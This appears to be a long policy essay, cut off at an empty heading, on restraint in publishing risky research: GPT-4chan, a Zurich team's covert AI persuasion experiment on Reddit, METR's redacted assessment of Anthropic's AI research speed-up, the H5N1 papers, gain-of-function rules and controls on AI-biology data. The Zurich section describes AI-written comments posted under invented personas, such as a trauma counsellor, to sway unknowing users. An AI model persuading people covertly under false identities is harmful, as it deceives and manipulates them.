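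Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, organised an open letter, which 360 people had signed by 5 July. Signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and staff of DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure" and that he "undermines the responsible practice of AI science". They accepted that a researcher might have good reasons to train a model on toxic language, for instance to detect it, but they objected to the deployment and the deception.

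This made the letter easier to defend than the 2020 letter to Springer, whose signatories asked publishers to refuse a whole class of research. But the later letter also contained no demand that anybody could meet. Its signatories did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model, which suggests that they wrote after the company had restricted it. The first week of individual complaints and Delangue's own dislike of the experiment explain the restriction better than the letter does.

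Kilcher called the episode a prank and "light-hearted trolling". When critics spoke of harm, he replied that he had repeatedly asked for "an actual, concrete instance" and had not received one. This reply has some force, because /pol/ was already full of hateful posts, and nobody could show that his model's 30,000 posts had changed what any reader thought or did. But readers of an anonymous board leave few traces, so the lack of a known victim is weak evidence that there was none. Kilcher had also experimented on thousands of people without asking them, and the usual rule for such experiments is that the researcher must show beforehand that the risk is acceptable, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

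The letter probably had less effect on Kilcher than it would have had on a doctoral student, because he reached his audience through YouTube and did not need conferences to accept his work. Its more likely audience was other researchers. The signatories wrote that the field had no shared norms for releasing such models. A young researcher could see from the 360 public signatures, many from prominent people, how senior colleagues would react to a similar stunt, although nobody has measured whether the letter deterred anyone.

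### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The next dispute also began with AI-written comments passed off as human on a forum, but this time the experimenters had a university's approval. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted the comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). Members state an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a way to measure persuasion.

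The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Members of the team read the comments before posting them but never disclosed that a machine had written them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of the identities the software generated, among them a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

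The forum's volunteer moderators learned of the study only when the researchers told them afterwards as part of a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). They informed the members on 26 April 2025 in a long statement, a copy of which is in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rules, deceived its members and used another AI model to guess people's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. They had asked the university to block publication of the results.

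The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anybody. This reply is strong though incomplete, because a study of old discussions can test whether paid judges find an AI's argument convincing, but not whether the argument would change the mind of someone who believes they are talking to a person.

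Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university at first stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning. The university's ethics commission considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had carried out the research.

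The university changed its position after Reddit's threat and a wave of press coverage, so these are more likely to have caused the change than the moderators' original complaint, which the university had already answered. But Reddit and the press would have had little to react to if the moderators had not made their complaint public. Researchers elsewhere also criticised the study, but no joint letter from them seems to have influenced the decision.

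### What the decision not to publish prevented

By the time the university announced the decision, 404 Media had a draft of the paper and had reported its contents. The main result, that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, soon appeared in a PC Gamer headline. Anyone planning a persuasion campaign could learn from the press that it might work, and the method needed only an ordinary language model and some Reddit accounts.

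The decision did stop the team from publishing a peer-reviewed paper from the experiment. This was a real penalty, because academic careers depend on publications, and it also denied legitimacy to a practice that critics considered unethical. Retracting papers that used children's photographs without consent works in the same way. Retraction cannot undo what happened to the people involved, but it shows the next team that such data may be worthless to them.

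Withholding the paper also had a drawback, because the striking number now circulates without peer review. A ratio like "three to six times" depends on which human comments the researchers used for comparison. Suppose 100 human comments change three minds, and all three successes come from the 20 most careful comments. The careful commenters then succeed 15% of the time. An AI that also succeeds 15% of the time is five times as persuasive as the average commenter but no better than a careful one. A reviewer would require the team to say which comparison it had made before the journal printed the number.

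Publishing the paper with a prominent account of what was wrong with the study, as some security conferences have done with controversial papers, would have allowed that scrutiny but also rewarded the researchers. Whether rewarding them is worse than losing the scrutiny depends on whether other teams are likely to copy the experiment. The case for refusing to publish is stronger than usual here because covert accounts are cheap and any group that studies persuasion could run them.

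### Who had the power to stop it

| Case | Who decided | What had already happened | What the decision prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, the maker | OpenAI had published the method and a small model | Public access to the full model for six to nine months |
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face, the host | 30,000 posts and over 1,000 downloads | Further downloads from the main site |
| Zurich study | The university and its researchers | Over 1,700 comments, and a draft in journalists' hands | A peer-reviewed paper |

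OpenAI could do the most because it acted before anybody else had the model. It also had the greatest interest in the outcome, so the accusation of hype was hard to disprove. Hugging Face had less to gain or lose, and could restrict a model overnight without a committee. But a host sees a model only after its maker has finished it, and cannot recall copies, just as Microsoft and Duke University could not recall copies of the face datasets they took offline.

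The University of Zurich's best opportunity to intervene came when its ethics reviewers examined the plan for the experiment. They let it go ahead, much like the review board that decided the study of Linux developers was not research on people. Once the experiment was over, the university could control only what happened to the results.

Researchers acting together did not make the decision about release or publication in any of the three cases. They could criticise whoever did, and their criticism worked best on Hugging Face, which depended on their goodwill because its users were largely the same people who were complaining.

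### What companies withhold in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI quoted its charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. By 2026 the leading companies were deciding for themselves how much to reveal, and disputes had moved from individual models to the evidence about how fast the companies were progressing.

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company, had given METR's staff unusual access to internal data. METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times as fast, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that the use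 of AI in the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it did not want confidential details to speed up its competitors' work.

People who fear a race between AI companies have reason to welcome Anthropic's secrecy about how it sped up its research, because the details could help rivals do the same. This makes the details what Bostrom called an information hazard, and researchers who want to restrict access to biological models and data give a similar reason. But the details are also trade secrets, so the company would want to hide them even if it did not care about safety. OpenAI faced similar suspicion about its motives in 2019, but it had published its method, so other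 researchers could test its claims within months. Outsiders cannot reproduce an assessment that depends on Anthropic's private records.

METR had arranged in advance that it could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR publicly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

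Such work can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where METR noted it. That report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might slip out of control. The November assessment examined how quickly a company was improving its models, and evidence about that is more useful to a competitor.

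Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report, including the parts it had removed. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

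Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. His request is a fair test of the company's stated reason, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, and evidence given to it in confidence would help other developers only if somebody leaked it.

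## The bird-flu papers of 2011 and the pauses that followed

In December 2011, the US government asked two journals to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. It had no prior agreement allowing such redactions, unlike Anthropic, which had agreed with METR beforehand that it might redact METR's 2026 assessment. The journals eventually printed both papers in full, but the dispute led to two pauses in the research and to federal rules that officials were still rewriting in 2026.

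### Two experiments and a request to the journals

The papers concerned H5N1, an influenza virus that was devastating bird populations. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. Two teams made versions that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research, showing that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research,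 funded both studies.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts on research that others could misuse, whether the papers were safe to publish. The first copies reached eight of its members in October 2011, with orders to destroy them after reading, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board could advise the government and the journals but had no power over either. The dispute then went as follows:

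- **20 December 2011:** NIH announced that the board wanted the papers published without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed this request to the journals, which the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP described as unprecedented in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).
- **20 January 2012:** Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.
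- **February 2012:** At a meeting of the World Health Organization (WHO), the two teams presented unpublished data and explained their results. They then revised both papers.
- **30 March 2012:** The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some clarifications.
- **April 2012:** The director of NIH, Francis Collins, accepted the new advice.
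- **June 2012:** By the end of the month, both papers were in print with their methods.
- **23 January 2013:** The researchers ended their pause, which had lasted just over a year.

### The researchers' pause

*Researchers agree influenza research moratorium* (Research Professional News, 2012) reports that 39 signatories agreed to stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to stop experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. They defended the research as safe and important, and said they wanted time for an international discussion.

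The idea for the pause came partly from outside their group. Paul Keim, the chair of the advisory board, promoted it together with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

The pause was collective action, and it worked while it lasted because the people who signed were the people doing the experiments, so no editor or host had to enforce it. But the signatories also decided when to end it. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed to safety reviews by experienced professionals and to the Dutch commission that had found the Rotterdam laboratory's conditions adequate. They had a reasonable case, but they were arguing to resume their own work, and critics who thought the experiments should never resume had no vote.

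### Reasons for leaving out the methods

The board's members worried first about misuse, because they thought the papers as written would let somebody else build a strain that spread between mammals. The papers posed an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, since the danger depended on the findings being true.

They also worried about accidents. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported in *US biosecurity board revises stance on mutant flu studies* that the board expected publication to draw more laboratories into the work. If each laboratory had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an escape that started an outbreak, two laboratories working for ten years would have about a 2% chance of causing one, and twenty would have about an 18% chance.

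The board wanted the discovery itself made public. Until then nobody had been sure that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and health officials could still have learned from a redacted paper that it could. NIH said the government was building a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

### Reasons for publishing them

Supporters of full publication thought the details would be more useful than a warning alone. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, Fouchier argued that people who monitor the virus in birds could look for the changes he had identified, and that the risk of malicious use was small. Kawaoka added that some of these changes were already present in wild viruses.

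By March 2012 most of the board agreed. The majority wrote in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the findings might also help officials decide which strains to prepare vaccines against. They were also concerned that countries where the virus was common, whose cooperation every other country needed, might conclude that the United States was withholding useful health information. The WHO had already warned that the H5N1 research could undermine a 2011 agreement under which countries share influenza viruses and the benefits of studying them.

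Six of the 18 members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The majority read the revised paper as showing that the altered virus was not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought the revised paper appeared to be as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because a virus in the wild might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, and officials who watched for the published changes could miss the real threat. They thought existing surveillance was too slow anyway to catch a fast-spreading strain before it had travelled.

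Most of the board's members had decided that the paper, after revision, was less dangerous than they had first believed. If four of them had agreed with the minority, the board would have voted 10 to 8 against publication, so the vote does not show that experts had settled the general question of when to withhold methods.

### Why redaction failed

The plan to publish a redacted version depended on a system for sharing the removed details with people who needed them, but none existed. In March the board still called this a critical need and said that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, removing the methods meant keeping them from everyone, including health officials in the countries most at risk. Redaction therefore had much greater drawbacks than had been apparent in December, when NIH was promising to share the details.

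The other large problem was that the review came late. Both teams had finished their experiments before the board saw the papers, and Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. The board concluded that officials should look for such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for publication.

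Only the Dutch government tried to use the law. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the government was using export controls to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. This delayed the paper, but the government eventually let him send it. Export law would also have made selective sharing harder, because sending restricted methods to a health official abroad is itself an export.

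The board's request therefore delayed the papers by about six months. US officials used that time to write rules for future research, not to build defences against this virus. The day before the board announced its reversal, the government issued a policy for federally funded research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Agencies had to check whether a project might have any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily, and were allowed to refuse funding if they could not reduce the risk.

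Epstein points out that this policy would have caught both bird-flu projects before they began. It also revived a recommendation the board made in 2007, which had led to nothing for five years. The outcry over the two papers almost certainly explains the timing.

In February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause, the US health department added stricter conditions for H5N1 experiments. The researchers had cited a workshop on the draft conditions as one reason to resume, so their pause gave officials time to finish the conditions. But officials had started making policy within three months of the first dispute and would probably have finished without the pause.

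### Two rival statements in 2014

In 2014 attention turned to safety at the government's own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of influenza with H5N1.

The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, responded with a joint statement asking researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods. A second group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. The group added that risks and benefits are difficult to weigh accurately because discoveries are often unexpected.

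That last point is true of nearly all basic research, and funders rightly do not ask a laboratory studying yeast to prove that its work will pay off. Epstein argues that it cannot justify an experiment that could start a pandemic, because the possible loss is far greater than the money and effort lost on a disappointing yeast project. In his view, a vague hope of learning something useful is not enough, since the same hope would justify any risk, and researchers who cannot say what benefit they expect from such an experiment should not begin it.

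A rough estimate of the risk, based on laboratories' records of spills, infections and failed equipment, would help to tell a small risk from an intolerable one. Scientists for Science could object that the Cambridge group's condition was impossible to meet, because nobody can calculate the chance of an accident that has never happened, but the group did not ask for certainty.

On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Officials said the pause would last until they had completed a broad deliberation, which came to include two symposia, a commissioned risk-benefit analysis, and another report from the board.

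This was very close to what the Cambridge group had requested. Epstein attributes the pause to the laboratory accidents, but the bird-flu dispute and the Cambridge statement better explain why officials stopped this type of experiment. None of the accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus, and the government had already responded to them by ordering its laboratories to review their safety procedures. It is impossible to say how much the statement added to the older dispute.

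### The reviews that replaced the funding pause

The pause lasted just over three years for the health department, which introduced its own review in December 2017 and resumed funding such research. Other departments set up no equivalent review, so the pause still applied to them.

Under the new procedure, officials above the funding agency judged each proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The researchers had to show, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question and that the pathogen they would create was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls the second requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it is the most important. Studying a virus that would never have arisen outside the laboratory offers little protection, and such a virus could cause an outbreak only by escaping.

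Officials reviewed four projects in seven years. They approved two that the 2014 pause had halted, with changes intended to lower the risks and raise the benefits. They funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth in 2024.

Four is surprisingly few. Epstein contrasts it with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 probably worked at the same places, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If even a quarter of them were right, officials were missing most of the research the procedure was meant to catch.

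The definition had caused trouble before, because "gain-of-function" can mean any experiment that gives an organism a new property, or only the dangerous ones. In a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research on coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Anthony Fauci of NIH denied it. According to Epstein, Paul meant work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meant work that required the special review, so their claims did not contradict each other.

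### The 2024 policy, the 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House combined the existing rules into one government-wide policy that covered more kinds of pathogen. It left out the "No Blue Sky" principle, an omission Epstein found hard to explain. Agencies were to start using the policy in May 2025, but that month President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. NIH ended its funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, according to the University of Maine's research compliance office.

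The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. Earlier rules had required extra review, but this one forbids federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs approval from a new independent body. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

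A researcher who studies drug-resistant tuberculosis would therefore have to judge whether the risk of creating a more resistant strain is "substantial", which means a ban, or merely potential, which means a review. Under the policy, benefits for new medicines should also count against the possible harm, but it does not specify how much. Some supporters of tighter control dislike the policy because of this vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped to found the Cambridge Working Group, thinks the rules could prove too loose or too strict in practice, Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes they will discourage all research on infectious disease.

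Huxiu reported that about 40 projects had been on hold since 2025, and that roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials had reviewed only four projects between 2017 and 2024. Little of this tenfold increase in a single year can reflect a rise in dangerous experiments, because the government had changed what it counted as dangerous.

Most of the new system was not yet in place in late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue instructions, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, whose newest entry is dated 16 November, still lists the policy as a future change and advises institutions to watch for guidance. The suspended projects remain paused until NIH has its own procedure.

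The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on possible gain-of-function research, but it does not forbid publishing anything. That is less than the government asked of *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. However, officials can now make limits on sharing information a condition of a grant, so a researcher would have to accept them before doing the experiment rather than after writing the paper.

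### What the pauses changed

| Pause | Who called it | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Leading molecular biologists | Some recombinant DNA experiments | About seven months | Agreement on safety rules at Asilomar |
| 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Just over a year | The signatories declared it over |
| 2014–17 | US government | Federal funding for enhancing influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Just over three years | The health department began its own reviews |
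| Since 2025 | US government | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | 19 months by December 2026 | Still in force |

The bird-flu researchers partly modelled their pause on the precedent in the first row. In 1974 some of the biologists who had developed the technique for making recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources, asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk. NIH turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and did not propose a replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

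The scientists at Asilomar had an easier problem than the influenza researchers. They were worried about accidents, which better laboratories can prevent, and their organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. They also acted before the experiments had become common, when they had little to give up by agreeing to rules. The influenza researchers paused after the disputed experiments, and no laboratory precaution could deal with the fear that somebody else would copy the methods. In both cases, scientists could stop themselves for a few months or a year, but the restrictions lasted only once NIH and the health department tied them to grants.

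The attempt to keep the two bird-flu papers, or at least their methods, from being published delayed them by only six months. The larger change was in funders' rules, not in journals' rules. Researchers also stopped their own experiments for a year, and the government later froze federally funded ones for three years. Officials made most of these changes, but the researchers who signed the 2012 letter achieved the first pause, and those who signed the Cambridge statement may have helped bring about the second.

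It is unknown whether the field as a whole turned away from such experiments. Nobody seems to have counted the relevant papers or projects before, during and after the pauses. NIH publishes the grants it awards, so a count is possible. It would need a comparison with influenza research that the pauses did not affect, and a fixed definition of risky research, because the government has changed its definition several times since 2012.

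A fall in federally funded projects would not prove that the work had stopped, because none of the US rules covers laboratories that take no federal money. The 2026 policy only encourages those laboratories to follow it. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning the research.

Some of the work may also move to computers. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on a US list of concern. Instead, the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used AI to design a virus (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes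 biological research more dangerous*, 2026).

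## Attempts to restrict publication where AI meets biology

The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research barely affects purely computational work, so limits on AI tools for biology have come mainly from the people who build them. In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins promised to check their software for dangers before sharing it. Over the next two years, other groups asked for controls on the data used to train such software, and editors at *Science* had to decide how to publish two sensitive studies. Nearly all of these efforts concerned information that might help somebody cause an epidemic.

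### The protein designers' commitments of March 2024

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the safety of AI in protein design, which is used to develop medicines, vaccines and enzymes. The summit led to a joint statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). More than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries had signed it when it came out on 8 March 2024, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) gave the number as 154. By April 2025 the statement's list of signatories had 186 names, so only 32 people joined in the 13 months after the first week.

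The signatories made ten voluntary commitments, including to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, evaluate their software for risks before release, meet regularly to review the field, and report worrying practices. They also agreed to buy made-to-order synthetic DNA only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. The signatories called DNA manufacture a key checkpoint, because a protein that exists only on a computer cannot hurt anyone. Two of them, David Baker and George Church, had asked in *Science* that January for companies to screen and log all the DNA they make, as the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) reports.

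The signatories favored openness by default. They would restrict access to a system only if it had "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and they warned against overstating risks as an excuse to limit open science. But they did not define a meaningful risk or say who would judge one, and each signatory could carry out the commitments in whatever way seemed appropriate. Two laboratories with similar software could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing it, and both could claim to have kept the commitments.

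In the statement, the signatories mentioned making screening a condition for publication as one way to support it. Journal editors could easily enforce this by asking authors where they bought their DNA, much as they already ask for proof of ethics approval. But this was only an example of what signatories might do, and nobody promised to do it.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science* that argued for government oversight, called the commitments a "crucial first step". The protein designers kept meeting, and in January 2025 a workshop building on the commitments produced a list of recommended actions. The list, summarised in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, focused on making DNA screening work against AI-designed molecules.

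### Two statements in 2025

In February 2025 researchers met at Asilomar, where scientists had agreed safety rules for genetic engineering 50 years earlier. The organisers sought separate statements, which they called entreaties, rather than a single agreed text, and participants spent the three months after the meeting drafting and endorsing them. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 were published. Each needed endorsement from only 10% of attendees, so publication is weak evidence of broad agreement among them.

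The statement on AI had wider support. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. The drafters proposed tiered "data access levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. They said tiers would not be enough without other measures, such as checking users' credentials.

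During the 2025 Asilomar conference, civil society groups, scientists and academics issued an open statement questioning its democratic legitimacy. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they demanded an end to self-regulation by scientists. They had a point, because the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say. The same was true of the 2012 pause in influenza research, which the participating researchers themselves chose to end. But the conference participants could only make recommendations, and the AI group's ideas would need outside enforcement to have much effect.

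The next statement came in July 2025 from the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group linked to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* lists 43 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They warned that AI could make it easier to cause harm with biology and could let people create pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. They asked governments, industry, universities, philanthropies and civil society to develop rules and technical safeguards together.

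The forum's signatories did not mention limits on publication, and they addressed so many parties that none could accept or refuse the request. By the test Pi and colleagues used, which requires a specific demand of an identifiable party, the statement was closer to a manifesto than a campaign. The protein designers had promised less, but their promises were about their own conduct, so others could later ask whether they had kept them.

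### Five levels for new data

In February 2026 *Science* published a proposal for five Biosecurity Data Levels, which would put the Asilomar participants' idea of tiers into practice. In a workshop paper explaining the scheme, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and code are now easy to get, while biological data still take money and expertise to produce, so controls on data may be among the most effective ways to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. As evidence that data matter, they cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on tasks involving certain viruses after their makers left out data on those viruses.

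| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Proposed condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses more harmful to people | Approval of the intended use |
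| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous to people than natural ones | Vetting beforehand |

Laboratories already use numbered safety levels for work with live organisms, but that scale is unrelated to the one for data sets. A data set can be assigned a high level even if the experiments that produced it needed few precautions.

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their software and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Nobody has yet run such a system at the scale needed to train large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

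The scheme would cover only data that scientists have not yet created. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control dangerous data before they become widely available to AI developers. That is no longer possible for data already on public servers, just as Microsoft and Duke University could not recall their face datasets. A ban on old biological data would burden researchers who follow the rules and barely affect anyone else.

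Because of the exemption, the scheme cannot reduce what models can learn from data that are already public, so its value depends on future data being much more informative than existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will be, since laboratories are quickly getting better at measuring what viruses do, in addition to reading their genes. But they acknowledge that some models work without such measurements, and that the levels would need revision if models learn enough from ordinary data. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND, who helped to write the proposal, told Scientific American that it is unclear how training data translate into a model's abilities (Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*).

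Who would run the scheme matters as much as the levels. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. They designed its rules in response to complaints about earlier oversight:

- **Clear categories.** US policy has often asked scientists whether they could "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result, which different people answer differently. The Board would instead list the types of virus, the properties measured and the amounts of data that count.
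- **A neutral judge.** The NIH both pays for research and oversees much of it, and leaves many decisions to committees at the universities that receive the money.
- **Deadlines and appeals.** Some scientists who asked NIH committees for human genetic data have waited months and had almost no way to challenge a refusal.
- **Everyone covered.** Most earlier rules, including the policy of July 2026, bind only researchers who take federal money.

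A laboratory head would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would check the decision. This timing would avoid the main failure of the bird-flu dispute, in which officials considered the risk only after two teams had written their papers. The proposal would also lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that health officials could share data quickly. This exception would partly address the bird-flu panel's concern about withholding information from the countries most at risk.

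The scheme would work only if other countries adopted it, since a laboratory elsewhere could publish similar data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that governments can agree because none gains from the spread of such abilities. That may be too hopeful, because a government might worry about misuse and still want its own scientists to publish first.

### The Microsoft study and managed access

Four months before it published the proposal, *Science* accepted a paper on the condition that some of its material stayed restricted. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. The team, led from Microsoft, found that the software missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and worked with the software's makers to fix it. The trade site GlobalSpec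 reported that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous designs. The designs existed only on computers, so nobody knew whether the proteins would work.

The article is public, including its finding that the software had a weakness. With the journal's agreement, the authors withheld the more sensitive data and code, which they sorted into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want access apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works on DNA screening, and give their employer and reason. A committee of experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

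In 2012 the plan to redact the bird-flu papers collapsed largely because no such third party existed. The Microsoft team also had an easier problem, because only a limited number of companies needed the details and they could update their software. This made it one of the cases in which telling defenders first hurts attackers more than anyone else. No similar update can fix the risk from a new finding about a virus.

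Tessa Alexanian, the second author, is a technical lead at IBBIS, so a scientist who suspects a mistake in the study has to request the data from an organisation with a stake in the study. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have the right expertise, but IBBIS could reassure outsiders by publishing how many applications it receives, how many it refuses and why. Managed access still permits more scrutiny than outright rejection, which left nobody able to test the Harrisburg group's 80% figure.

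Two of the authors, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, had signed the protein designers' statement, whose signatories promised not to turn safety tests into guides to misuse. The study fits that promise well, but the authors would probably have been careful without it. Their co-authors included James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience and Kevin Flyangolts, who runs the screening company Aclid. Such companies have a strong commercial reason not to publish the details of flaws in their own screening.

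Others have since suggested managed access for AI tools themselves, including Carter and Butchello in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which NTI published in January 2026. Restricting a tool is harder than restricting one paper's data, because many more people have good reasons to use it, and someone has to decide whether to give each of them access.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

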